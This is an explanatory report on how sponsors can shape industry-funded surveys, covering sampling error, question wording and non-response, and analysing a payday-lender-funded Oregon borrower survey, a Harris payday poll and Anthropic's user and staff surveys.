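# Industry-funded surveys as evidence: payday lending and AI developers' surveys of users and staff

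## What is an industry-funded survey, and where can the sponsor affect the result?

An industry-funded survey is one that a company or trade body with a stake in the subject pays for or runs itself. Whoever pays is the sponsor, even if someone else designs the survey or writes it up. Some of these surveys concern whether the sponsor's product does harm. Regulators may have little other evidence, because they lack the company's customer list. Payday lenders have sponsored surveys of this kind, and more recently AI developers have too.

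A payday loan is a small loan, generally $500 or less, due in one payment on the borrower's next payday. According to *What is a payday loan?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lenders do not generally check whether the borrower can afford it. They take a post-dated check or permission to debit the borrower's bank account. A fee of $15 per $100 is common, so a borrower who takes $300 for two weeks repays $345. That is 15% for two weeks, or 390% a year over 26 two-week periods, against roughly 12% to 30% on a credit card. In some states, a borrower who cannot repay can pay the $45 fee and delay repaying the $300 for another two weeks, for another $45. Borrowing $300 for four weeks then costs $90, according to the CFPB's *What are the costs and fees for a payday loan?* Lenders and their critics disagree about whether people are better off with such loans available,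 and one lender paid for a survey of borrowers in Oregon and Washington that was directly relevant to this question.

AI developers, the companies that build and sell advanced AI models, survey their users, the public and their own staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has surveyed all three. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears, and 80,508 people took part. The Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026) polled 51,993 Americans on subjects such as job loss and regulation. The user survey in the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (Anthropic, 2026) covers how people think AI is changing their work. Staff surveys cover productivity and what the models can do. Anthropic has polled as few as sixteen staff about a new model's abilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026)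 found that 91% of Anthropic staff but 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

### Chance error and bias

*The total survey error framework*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, uses a thought experiment in which the same survey is run 1,000 times, each time with new respondents. The estimates vary because each sample contains different people, and this variation is chance error. Bias is any difference between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the true value.

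Chance error has a formula. For a simple random sample, the margin of error on a proportion is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the margin wide enough to take in the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeats. Pollsters usually work it out at p = 0.5, where it is largest. With 400 respondents, √(0.25/400) is 0.025, and the margin is 4.9 percentage points. With 1,000 respondents the square root is 0.0158 and the margin 3.1 points, so a result of 50% has a confidence interval (the range of true values compatible with the sample, counting chance error only) from 46.9% to 53.1%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. Subgroups have wider margins of their own: 200 people within a sample of 1,000 give 6.9 points.

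This formula does not account for bias. Suppose that half of all payday borrowers regret their loans, but only 30% of those on a lender's list of current customers do. A random sample of 400 people from the list will give about 30%, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. A random sample of 40,000 will give about 30%, plus or minus 0.45 points. The larger sample estimates regret among listed customers more precisely, but its result is still about 20 points too low for all borrowers.

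*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and the Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses a wave, was 14 points too high. An Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of postal addresses, was 4.2 points off at that date, and its confidence interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

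Bradley and colleagues express a survey's error as the product of three terms: the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer, the square root of (N−n)/n for a sample of n from a population of N, and the spread of answers in the population. With 250,000 respondents out of about 250 million adults, the second term is about 32, and for a yes-or-no question the third is at most 0.5. A correlation of 0.01 can then produce an error of about 16 points, so a very slight tendency for vaccinated people to respond more often is enough to make a huge survey badly wrong. The Census Bureau had no commercial interest in its survey's findings, either, which is a reason not to infer a motive from a biased result.

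A quoted margin of error can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. The American pollsters' association, AAPOR, restricts the margin to surveys in which everyone has a known, non-zero chance of selection, and excludes online panels that people opt into (*Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval*, 2023). Anthropic quotes ±0.6 points for its poll of 51,993 people. But the respondents came from polling firm YouGov's online panel, whose members sign up to take surveys, and YouGov filled quotas by age, gender, education and ethnicity. The ±0.6 doesn't account for how people who join such panels differ from people who don't.

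### Topic, sampling frame and contact

A sponsor can affect a survey's result without altering any answers, starting with the choice of what to ask about. A lender might ask customers whether branch staff treated them well but never ask what they paid in fees over the year. Both are fair questions, but only the second has much to do with harm. Lists of options also limit what a survey covers. In the Public Record, Anthropic asked people to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 and flag worries from a list of 20, so they could not choose a hope or worry that was missing from the lists.

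The sponsor can next affect the sampling frame, the list from which the surveyor draws people to survey. The frame has to include the full target population, a point Groves and Couper make about surveys of low-income people in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*. A lender's file of current customers leaves out people who gave up on payday loans, and perhaps those who defaulted. A list of Claude account holders has a similar gap. Anthropic acknowledges that the people it interviewed were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. For a survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic recruited 132 people through internal channels and direct outreach, which meant that someone chose whom to approach.

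At the contact stage, the sponsor's name can affect who replies. *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* reports an experiment in which researchers mailed a survey to people whose support for the March of Dimes, an American health charity, they already knew. More people replied when the letter named the University of Michigan as sponsor than when it named the charity. Supporters of the charity were more likely to reply in both cases, which produced non-response bias (error that arises because those who answer differ from those who do not), and the bias was greater when the letter named the charity. A sponsor that honestly tells people it is paying for a survey may therefore make the sample worse.

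### Questions and answer options

In the best-known experiment on question wording, from 1941, Donald Rugg asked a random half of a sample whether the United States should *allow* public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should *forbid* them. Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would "not allow" the speeches but only 54% would "forbid" them, although the two answers seem equivalent.

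The effect is robust, though it does not appear in every survey. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, note that it reappeared in 36 repeats of the experiment across ten countries. Frankovic cites a 1989 American survey about a speech by an admitted communist in which it vanished, with 34% saying they would forbid the speech and 35% saying they would not allow it. Silber and colleagues studied a different change, from asking whether an opponent of religion should be "allowed to speak" to asking whether he should be "allowed the freedom to speak". In a 1974 American survey, the extra words had raised approval from 65.8% to 71.7%. In their own experiments, the extra words raised approval again in the United States and four other countries, but not in the remaining six. Nobody can reliably predict the size of a wording effect by reading the questions,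 so the sound procedure is to do as Rugg did and give each version to a random half of the sample, then publish both results.

A leading question is one whose wording pushes people towards an answer, even if nothing in it is false. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 68% of Americans in January 2003 favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% favored it. A supporter of the war could call the longer version leading, and an opponent could say the same of the shorter one. A sponsor who pretests several defensible wordings can use whichever produces the result it prefers.

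Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports that the bias can inflate estimates of such beliefs by up to 50%. The question "My loan helped me through an emergency: agree or disagree?" would be prone to the same bias. Pew Research Center prefers asking respondents to choose between two opposed statements.

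Social desirability is the pull towards answers that make the respondent look good, and it can affect surveys in both industries. Karlan and Zinman's *Lying About Borrowing* (2008) compared what people told interviewers with administrative records of their loans, and found that nearly half of recent borrowers did not report their high-interest loans. Among women, the figure was 62% when a man asked and 42% when a woman did, so the choice of interviewer can shift a result. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes a survey in which about 60% of students said they used AI, but respondents put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The researchers attribute the gap to shame, although the broadcaster KQED pointed out that students may also overestimate what their peers do.

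Employees at a company that wants its staff to use AI may instead over-report how much they use it. When the host of Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* suggested this, Alex Imas, one of the researchers, agreed that context matters. Anthropic gave its engineers a questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, whose first item is the respondent's name. It is unknown whether this changed anyone's answers, but an engineer may hesitate to say, under their own name, that their employer's main product slows them down.

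The choice of answer options can also affect the result. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters picked the economy as the issue that mattered most to them when it was on a list of five, but only 35% named it when asked without a list. The productivity question in Anthropic's staff questionnaire has one option for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done, running from "0-20% more" to over 100%. Someone who is unsure and ticks near the middle of the list will report a gain of between 20% and 60%. If nearly everyone gains, detail is most useful on that side of the scale, but the single option for losses puts someone whom Claude slows by 5% in the same category as someone it slows by half.

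The order of questions can also affect the answers. In December 2008, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going when they had just been asked about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they had not. Anthropic's interviews of Claude users asked about hopes before concerns, and the company acknowledges that this may have led people to dwell on the positive.

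### Follow-up, analysis and publication

Once the first answers are in, the sponsor decides how many reminders to send and when to stop. This can affect the result, because people who reply quickly may hold different views from those who are reluctant. A survey with two rounds also loses respondents between them, which is called attrition. Borrowers who have moved or lost a phone line are hard to find again and quite possibly in worse trouble than the rest. The sponsor also chooses whose answers to query. If it asks only people who gave an inconvenient answer whether they understood the question, some of them will change their answers, and misunderstandings that favor the sponsor will stay in the data.

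Choices made in analysis can also change a survey's result. Anthropic reported that 64% of Americans worry about AI taking jobs, counting as worried anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale, down to "somewhat worried". A stricter definition would have given a smaller number. The broad one made the public look more anxious about the sponsor's product, so such choices need not favor the sponsor. Analysts also decide how to weight the sample, counting some respondents more heavily to match the population. The Facebook vaccine survey did not weight on education, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults.

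Finally, the sponsor decides whether to publish. It can commission five surveys and release only the two it likes, without falsifying either. Readers can seldom detect this, though a promise made in advance helps. Anthropic says it will repeat the Public Record regularly, so a missing round would be noticeable.

### Who paid, who controlled the design, and who gains

Knowing who funded a survey is not enough to tell who made the choices described above. A lender might give a grant to a university economist who picks the sample, writes the questions and has a contractual right to publish whatever the results are. That lender would control very little of the survey. Another lender might hire a polling firm to put the lender's own questions to the lender's own list. Readers could not tell from the firm's name on the cover who had designed the survey. In the Public Record, YouGov carried out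 the fieldwork and Anthropic decided what counted as "worried".

People who neither paid for a survey nor designed it can also gain from its result. A polling firm may hope for another contract. Staff surveyed about their employer's product depend on that product for their careers, and a consumer group campaigning against payday loans benefits from the opposite result to the one that helps the lender. Each of these is a conflict of interest, which means that a person or organization producing evidence gains from a particular result. The term describes their position and does not imply misconduct.

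A payday lender gains when borrowers report that its loans helped them, so it is clear which survey results would serve its interest. This is harder to identify for an AI developer. If staff report that a model makes them far more productive, that helps sell the model, but it may also be a reason to put stricter safeguards on it.

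## What did the payday-lender-funded Oregon survey find, and does the finding hold?

In July 2007 Oregon capped what payday lenders could charge, and most of them left the state. The industry paid for a telephone survey of borrowers in Oregon and neighboring Washington as the cap took effect, and for a second round five months later. In *Restricting Consumer Credit Access* (2008), Dartmouth College economist Jonathan Zinman used the answers to argue that the cap had harmed Oregon borrowers on average.

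The survey is good evidence that Oregonians took out fewer payday loans after the cap, but much weaker evidence that they were worse off. The second finding depends on a net change of 23 people's answers, and it is no longer statistically significant after a standard correction for testing several outcomes at once.

### The rate cap and the sponsor

In 2006 the average payday loan in Oregon was $328 and the average charge was $54, according to *Payday Lending* (Caskey, 2010), a research review by a Swarthmore College economist. From July 1, 2007, lenders could charge only about $10 per $100 borrowed and had to give borrowers at least 31 days to repay. Zinman puts the new maximum at 150% a year. Ten dollars per $100 over 31 days comes to only 118% a year, and the rest is probably interest, which Oregon capped at 36% a year that summer, according to *Short-Term Consumer Loans* (Coughlin, 2024).

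Oregon had 346 licensed payday outlets at the end of 2006, 105 in February 2008 and 82 that September. Washington was a natural comparison because its legislature had considered limits like Oregon's but still allowed lenders to charge $15 per $100 with no minimum term.

The Consumer Credit Research Foundation, a non-profit funded by payday lenders, sponsored the survey. Zinman disclosed this on the paper's first page and wrote that the foundation "did not exercise any editorial control over this paper". In a press release, which a news site reposted as *Payday Loan Rate Cap in Oregon Has Harmed, Not Helped Oregon Households* (redOrbit), the foundation added that it took no part in analyzing the data or drafting the study. Neither statement covers who wrote the questions or picked the lenders that supplied names.

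Evidence that Oregon's cap had hurt borrowers would also help lenders in debates outside the state. New Hampshire and Ohio passed their own limits in 2008, other states were considering them, and President-elect Obama wanted to extend a 36% federal cap from military households to everyone.

### From 17,940 names to 400 people

Four large payday lenders gave a survey firm the contact details of everyone who had borrowed from them in the previous three months. The firm telephoned 17,940 of these borrowers, chosen at random, between June 22 and July 11, 2007. It completed interviews with 6% of them, then called back between November 19 and December 2.

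The table shows how the sample shrank at each stage. Some of its figures come from *Is There Statistical Evidence that the Oregon Payday-Loan Rate Cap Hurts Consumers?* (2009), the most detailed critique of the study, by Assaf Oron, a statistician at the University of Washington. The state figures in the first row are estimates based on the response rates.

| Stage | Both states | Oregon | Washington |
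|---|---|---|---|
| Names drawn | 17,940 | about 7,500 | about 10,400 |
| First interview | 1,040 | 520 | 520 |
| Agreed to a second interview | 873 | 441 | 432 |
| Phone line still working | 697 | 368 | 329 |
| Second interview | 400 | 200 | 200 |

The results come from 400 people, 2.2% of the names drawn. As Oron points out, the respondent counts of exactly 520 and then exactly 200 in each state look like quotas. If the firm stopped calling when it had enough interviews, the sample would over-represent people who are easy to reach by phone.

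The sample may also lean towards people who are willing to tell a stranger about their loans. Borrowers often deny having had a payday loan, yet everyone in the first round reported a recent one. Caskey assumes that the firm left out anyone who denied it.

A list of recent borrowers is the right sample for studying the cap's effect on people who already relied on payday loans. It cannot show whether the cap helped people who would otherwise have taken out a first loan in autumn 2007 and then struggled to repay it, and supporters of a cap would want to count them too.

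The first round of interviews was also meant to measure conditions before the cap, but 11 of the 20 calling days fell after it began. In that round, 16.5% of Oregonians and 5.9% of Washingtonians said short-term loans had become harder to get. Some Oregon lenders had probably already cut back. If so, the survey would miss part of the cap's effect, good or bad.

### How difference-in-differences works

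A simple before-and-after comparison in Oregon would mix the effect of the cap with everything else that happened that autumn. Difference-in-differences tries to remove the rest by subtracting the change in a similar place that had no cap:

effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (Washington after − Washington before)

The clearest result is for payday borrowing. Everyone in the sample had a recent payday loan at the first interview. Five months later, 50.5% of the Oregon respondents had taken one out in the past three months. In Washington the share fell to 78.9% even without a cap, because some people stop borrowing anyway. The difference is 28.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.6. (The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample.) Chance in who was interviewed can't plausibly account for a gap that size, and Oron does not dispute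 it.

The method allows for permanent differences between the states. For example, 26.7% of the Washington respondents had household incomes above $50,000, compared with 14.8% in Oregon. That difference doesn't matter as long as the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the cap. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cap, so this has to be an assumption.

Zinman used respondents' employment status and their answers to two questions about their finances as evidence of harm. The main result uses a combined measure, "any adverse outcome", which counts anyone who was unemployed, said their finances had been getting worse over the last six months, or expected them to get worse. The table gives the before and after percentages for people who answered both times.

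| Outcome | Oregon | Washington | Gap in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 12.1 → 15.1 | 13.1 → 13.1 | +3.0 (3.8) |
| Unemployed or working part-time | 23.1 → 25.6 | 22.2 → 18.2 | +6.6 (4.1) |
| Finances getting worse | 17.2 → 20.7 | 18.1 → 15.6 | +6.0 (4.7) |
| Expects finances to get worse | 4.6 → 6.6 | 6.1 → 3.6 | +4.6 (2.7) |
| Any adverse outcome | 27.9 → 34.5 | 31.3 → 26.2 | +11.7 (5.5) |

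The share of people with "any adverse outcome" rose by 6.6 points in Oregon (from 55 to 68 of 197) and fell by 5.1 points in Washington (from 61 to 51 of 195). The headline result is the 11.7-point gap between these changes, so almost half of the apparent harm to Oregonians comes from an improvement among Washingtonians.

Zinman published the study in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in March 2010. Judging by Caskey's summary, that version has the same main percentages, although Caskey's table misprints the 11.7-point gap as 17.7.

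### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The 95% confidence interval for the headline result is 11.7 ± 1.96 × 5.5, or 0.9 to 22.5 points, so the cap could have harmed anywhere from about one borrower in a hundred to more than one in five.

A survey this small can reliably detect only large effects. For it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap, the true gap would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 15.4 points. That is a rise of about half from a starting level near 30%. If the true effect were the 11.7 points that Zinman estimated, a survey like this would find a significant result only a little over half the time. Any estimate below 10.8 points would not have been significant, so a significant result from this survey had to be large. Zinman acknowledges the problem in part, calling the unemployment estimates "severely underpowered" and warning that insignificant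 results "are not precise zeros".

Testing several outcomes also raises the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% level, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, but five independent tests have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of at least one. Oron criticizes Zinman for ignoring this problem, known as multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real effect) by the number of tests. The headline result has a p-value of about 0.033, and multiplying by the five outcomes in the table gives 0.17, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Widening the confidence interval to match gives −2.5 to 25.9 points, which includes zero.

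The Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be here, because the five outcomes overlap and the combined measure contains three of the others. Oron compared proportional changes instead of percentage points and got a corrected p-value of 0.12. Using a combined measure is also defensible, and it needs no correction if the researcher commits to it before seeing the data and tests only that. But Zinman does not mention doing so. None of the three components is significant at the 5% level alone in the unweighted data, and a reader cannot tell how many other combinations were possible.

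Oron goes too far by calling the combination meaningless, because losing a job and expecting to be poorer are both reasonable signs of trouble. Oron also says it includes part-time workers, but the 2008 table counts only the unemployed.

Zinman also tested whether the harm was concentrated among people who lost access to loans, as it should be if the cap did harm by taking loans away. He used the Washington data to predict which Oregonians would have kept borrowing without a cap, and found 75 who had stopped. The gap in adverse outcomes between these 75 and the 157 Washingtonians who were still borrowing was 16.2 points, with a standard error of 8.1. That gap is larger than 11.7 points, which is consistent with Zinman's explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish a difference.

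The comparison is also flawed because lenders require proof of a steady job. A group chosen because its members still have payday loans will therefore tend to leave out people who have recently lost work, while the Oregon group, chosen because its members have no loan, will tend to include them. Job losses would then make the Oregonians look worse off even if the cap had not harmed them.

### Late bills

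The survey also asked whether people had paid any bill late in the last three months. In Oregon the share fell from 85.7% (168 of 196 people) to 74.5% (146). In Washington it barely changed, from 75.6% to 76.1%. The difference between the two changes is again 11.7 points, this time in Oregon's favor, with a slightly smaller standard error of 5.2.

On the unweighted figures, the survey gives about as much reason to believe that the cap helped Oregonians pay their bills on time as that it left them worse off. Oron treats the late-bill result as one of the two most relevant findings. Zinman put it in a different table, with overdrafts and car-title loans, because he saw paying a bill late as a way of borrowing. Both views are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions. The fall in late payments means that Oregonians borrowed less in this way too if late payment is a substitute for payday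 loans, but that they were doing better if it is a sign of hardship.

Zinman's weighting, which tries to correct for people who dropped out and for differences between the states, shrinks the late-bill gap from 11.7 points to 2.8 in one version and 4.5 in another, and neither is significant. The same weighting increases the gap in adverse outcomes to 15.1 and 14.1 points. Oron complains that the adjustments consistently helped the lenders' case.

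For late bills, however, the first-round data are a good reason to distrust the unweighted figure. The Oregonians who stayed in the survey had paid late more often than those who dropped out (85.9% compared with 80.7%), while the Washingtonians who stayed had paid late less often (75.9% compared with 83.3%). Oregon's panel therefore started with an unusually high rate of late payment and Washington's with an unusually low one, so some drift back towards normal was likely. As a rough check, replacing the starting figures with those for all 520 people first interviewed in each state (82.7% in Oregon and 80.4% in Washington) reduces the gap to 3.9 points, close to Zinman's weighted estimates.

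A similar imbalance affects one part of the harm result. Among Washingtonians who stayed in the survey, 6.1% at first expected their finances to get worse, compared with 1.3% of those who dropped out. By the second round, the figure for those who stayed had fallen to 3.6%, close to the 3.1% for everyone first interviewed in the state. Much of Washington's apparent improvement in outlook could therefore be a return to normal. The same rough check reduces the gap in expectations from 4.6 points to 1.6, although Zinman's weighting increases it slightly, to between 5 and 6. Two reasonable adjustments can disagree this much because the unweighted result comes from only four more pessimists in Oregon and five fewer in Washington.

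Oron's preferred result also has the multiple comparisons problem. After Zinman had published the results, Oron selected five of the 18 reported questions as relevant and corrected for only those five, which raised the p-value for late bills from 0.009 to 0.04. Correcting for all 18 would raise it to about 0.16, almost the same as the corrected figure for Zinman's headline result.

No alternative to payday loans in the survey rose significantly in Oregon relative to Washington, although Zinman claims that former payday borrowers shifted partly to worse alternatives. The unweighted gap was zero for car-title loans, −2.0 points for credit card cash advances and +1.0 for bounced checks and overdrafts. Zinman bases his claim on broader measures of borrowing, which fell less than payday borrowing did. When overdrafts and late bills count as borrowing, the gap shrinks from 28.4 points to 9.0. But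 this would happen even if nobody switched, because someone who always paid the electric bill late and stops taking payday loans still counts as a borrower on the broad measure.

### Could the people who dropped out have changed the result?

Oron starts with the 94% of people who never gave a first interview. Of the 520 Oregonians who did, 430 had recently paid a bill late. If the other 7,000 or so Oregonians on the list had all paid on time, the true share would be 430 out of 7,500, or 6%. If they had all paid late, it would be 99%. Oron concludes that the survey's 83% figure is "almost meaningless".

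These are worst-case bounds, and the arithmetic is right. They assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, so they show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from assumptions. But their width is always 100% minus the response rate, so any survey with a 6% response rate has bounds 94 points wide, whoever funds it. The extremes would hold only if willingness to answer the phone almost perfectly predicted whether someone pays bills on time.

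Zinman's method is also less exposed to this problem than Oron suggests. If people who answer are, say, ten points more likely to pay late than those who don't in both rounds, the ten points cancel when one round is subtracted from the other. Non-response biases the estimate only if its effect changes between rounds by different amounts in the two states.

Attrition between the rounds is therefore a greater threat. Someone who lost their job in September and then lost their phone would be missing from the second round. To adjust for dropouts, Zinman used answers from the first interview to estimate each Oregonian's probability of staying in the survey. Someone who stayed despite a one-in-four chance of doing so counts as four people, and someone with an even chance counts as two. Zinman also gave more weight to Washingtonians who resembled Oregonians. Caskey considers this procedure reasonable.

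The weighting can correct only for differences that were visible in June and July. Zinman notes that if people in worsening circumstances are harder to reach, the survey will understate the harm from the cap. Oron objects that the weighting treats three groups who were not reinterviewed as one: 167 people who declined a second interview, 176 whose lines were disconnected, and 297 who had agreed and had working phones but whom the firm did not interview. People in the first two groups could easily differ from those who stayed, while the third group may be no different if the firm simply stopped at 200 people per state. Modeling the groups separately would have been better, though a sample that size provided little data for it.

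Oron's argument about phone lines is less convincing. At the second round, 16.6% of the Oregonians who had agreed to be called again had disconnected lines, compared with 23.8% of the Washingtonians. Oron counts this as a significant sign that Oregonians were doing better. But when the firm first called the 17,940 names, 18.6% of Oregon lines and 29.3% of Washington lines were already disconnected. Oregon already had an advantage at the start, and it shrank from 10.7 points to 7.3. Zinman's difference-in-differences estimate is 3.4 points *against* Oregon, with a standard error of 2.8, so it isn't significant. The rates from the two rounds are not quite comparable, because the first round covers all the numbers on the lenders' lists and the second covers only people who had recently answered. A disconnected line can also mean that someone moved or switched to a cell phone.

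Oron's claim that disconnections removed more people from the Washington panel is better supported. If those people were in financial trouble, the remaining Washingtonians would look financially healthier than the original panel, and Oregon would look worse by comparison.

### Was it the cap or the economy?

The second round took place just before the recession that began in late 2007. Oron argues that Oregon's economy was already weakening while Washington's was still doing well, so any decline in Oregonians' general finances is weak evidence about payday loans. Caskey makes the same objection, noting that Oregon's unemployment rate rose from 5.1% in January 2007 to 9.9% two years later, while Washington's rose from 4.6% to 7.5%.

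Most of that divergence came after the survey. Oregon's unemployment rate was 5.1% in the magazine Oregon Business's *June 07 employment and business filing indicators* and 5.3% in its *September 07 employment and business filing indicators*. Washington's rate was 4.4% in April, a record low, and 4.7% in November (Associated Press, *Washington jobless rate down to 4.7 percent*, 2007). From October to November, Oregon was the only state with a statistically significant change in employment, a gain of 7,500 jobs (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2007). These are first estimates, and Oron used later data, which may show a clearer split. Even so, differences of a few tenths of a point in state unemployment are far too small to produce an 11.7-point gap directly.

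They might still have done so indirectly. People with low incomes often feel a downturn early, and two of the three parts of the combined measure depend on how people felt about their finances. Falling house prices in California, which Oron suggests hurt Oregon's suppliers and contractors, could have made Oregonians gloomier before many of them lost work.

The survey compares only two states, so anything else that affected one and not the other that autumn would look like an effect of the cap, and the confidence interval does not account for this kind of error. Caskey notes, for example, that Vancouver's preparations for the 2010 Winter Olympics might have affected Seattle but not Portland.

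Zinman does little to address this risk. He mentions four years of job growth in both states and official forecasts that employment would level off, but he does not test whether borrowers in the two states had followed similar trends before 2007. He could not have tested this with the survey, which had only one round of interviews before the cap.

Zinman writes in the abstract that the evidence "suggests that restricting access caused deterioration" in Oregonians' finances. Oron is right that this is too strong for a two-state comparison with a borderline result. Zinman was more careful in the foundation's press release, saying that access to credit "can help some people" and that other studies had found the opposite. After Montana voted for a 36% cap in November 2010, *Reason* magazine summarized his conclusion as "restricting access to expensive credit harms consumers", in a passage reproduced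 in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Research by Jonathan Zinman quoted in Reason magazine* (2010). The summary left out the qualifiers "The results suggest" and "on average", which began and ended Zinman's own sentence.

### The questionnaire and who designed it

Zinman's paper quotes several questions but does not include the full questionnaire, so Oron could not check their wording or order. The order could matter because the survey asked whether short-term loans had become harder to get, and by the second round 38.8% of Oregonians said yes, compared with 9.0% of Washingtonians. If that question came just before the ones about personal finances, many more Oregonians than Washingtonians would have had a recent frustration in mind when they answered. There is no evidence that it did, but publishing the questionnaire would have settled the matter.

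Oron also points out that the survey apparently never asked people who had stopped taking payday loans why. Some may have wanted a loan but found the local branch closed. Others may have been put off by bad publicity or found something cheaper. The first group lost an option they valued and the others perhaps did not, so knowing their reasons would have helped a good deal in judging whether the cap did harm.

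Half of the Oregonians were still borrowing in the second round, at lower prices and for longer terms. Zinman acknowledges that the cap may have improved access to credit for some of them. The survey's average combines these borrowers with people who could no longer get a loan.

Oron compared the December 2008 paper with a March 2009 revision and found that Zinman had cut the passage on disconnected phones and seven questions from the borrowing table, including the one on late bills. Oron considered the phone and late-bill results the most favorable to the cap. The cuts could be innocent, since authors often shorten tables for journals and the weighted late-bill estimate was close to zero. The 2008 version also remained public. But someone who read only the revision would not have learned that the unweighted data contained a result as large as the headline result and in the opposite direction.

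Oron's most serious suspicion is that people from the industry designed the survey without credit, as "ghost surveyors". This is unproven, but Zinman's paper doesn't rule it out. He writes that the surveys were designed with difference-in-differences in mind, but not who designed them. He also thanks Pat Cirillo for details of how the survey was carried out, which he would hardly have needed if he had run the fieldwork himself. The statement about editorial control may be entirely accurate, and it could be so even if the industry wrote every question. However, Campaign for Accountability's *Academic for Hire* (2019) reports that a similar disclaimer in a later study funded by the same foundation was false.

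Oron's critique also has an interested party behind it. Oron wrote it unpaid at the request of Columbia Legal Services, a non-profit that gives legal help to vulnerable people in Washington, where legislators had been considering their own cap. Oron disclosed this and reported no editorial input from the group. The critique is still one-sided in places. It describes the late-bill and phone results as significant in Oregon's favor without mentioning that the phone gap existed before the survey began. It also calls Zinman's conclusions "utterly baseless", when it would be fairer to say the evidence is too weak to support them.

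### What larger studies found

Economists have since studied payday loans with far more data than 400 phone interviews, mostly by comparing places where the loans were legal with places where they weren't. Caskey reviews several of these studies. Donald Morgan and Michael Strain studied changes in access in eight states and Washington, D.C., between 1998 and 2008. Where payday lenders could operate, people bounced fewer checks and complained less often about debt collectors, but more of them filed for Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which a court sets up a repayment plan.

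Brian Melzer used about 25,000 survey responses from households with incomes of $15,000 to $50,000 in Massachusetts, New York and New Jersey, which did not allow payday lending. Some lived close enough to drive to a state that did and borrow there. Access to payday loans raised the share reporting hardship, such as being unable to pay rent or bills, by 5.1 percentage points from 29.2%. It raised the share postponing medical care by 4.5 points from 17.9%. These results point in the opposite direction from Zinman's in Oregon.

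Zinman also wrote a study with Scott Carrell on enlisted Air Force personnel at 67 bases in 35 states. The Air Force decides where its personnel live, so they cannot choose to be near a payday lender. The study found that access to payday loans raised the share who were ineligible to reenlist by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of 28%. Zinman was evidently willing to publish evidence against payday lending as well as for it.

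Two other studies, which examined access to payday loans and not caps, also disagree with each other. Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman used a Texas payday lender's records of about 145,000 first-time applicants to compare people just above and just below its credit-score cut-off. Approval appeared to raise Chapter 13 bankruptcy filings over the next two years by about 2.5 percentage points, from a base of around 2%, but the effect was not statistically significant among applicants closest to the cut-off. Adair Morse found that after floods, fires and other disasters in California, foreclosures rose by about 0.65 per 1,000 owner-occupied homes a quarter in areas with payday lenders, compared with 1.1 in areas without them.

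Baugh's *Payday borrowing and household outcomes* likewise describes the evidence as mixed, with several papers on each side. Caskey doubts all of these results because states and neighborhoods with payday lenders may differ from those without them in ways the researchers could not measure. To avoid this problem, Caskey suggests randomly granting payday loans to some applicants, denying others both payday loans and close substitutes, and following both groups' finances over time.

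## How much did the choice of respondents and the wording matter in other payday surveys?

In October 2013 the polling firm Harris Interactive telephoned 1,004 payday borrowers for the Community Financial Services Association of America, a trade body for payday lenders. According to Harris Interactive's *Payday Loans and the Borrower Experience* (2013), 84% said that repaying their most recent loan had been easy, and only about one in five wanted the government to restrict payday loans more tightly. Three years later, a survey of payday borrowers for a non-profit that wanted cheaper loans found that 70% favored more regulation. The choice of respondents and the questions each explain some of that gap, and the effect of each can be roughly estimated.

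### Borrowers who had already repaid

The trade body invited 12 member companies to supply customer records for the Harris poll, and five did. They sent 281,031 records directly to Harris and were instructed not to copy in the trade body, so it could not pick individual respondents. But the sampling frame included only people who had made the final repayment on a two-week loan of $700 or less in July or August 2013. That excluded anyone who still owed money on their loan or had defaulted. It included people who repaid in August and borrowed again the next day, and Harris asked them about the loan they had finished.

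A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 people take out a first loan each month. Eighty repay within two weeks, and 95% of them find it easy. The other 20 keep renewing for ten months before they repay, and 40% of them find it easy.

| | Finish repaying in a given month | In debt on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week borrowers | 80 | 40 |
| Ten-month borrowers | 20 | 200 |
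| Share finding repayment easy | 84% | 49% |

A survey of people who finished repaying that month would get Harris's 84%. But ten-month borrowers stay in debt 20 times as long as two-week borrowers, so they make up most of the people who owe money on any given day, and only 49% of that group find repayment easy. People who never repay would not change the 84%, however many there were, because the survey would not include them.

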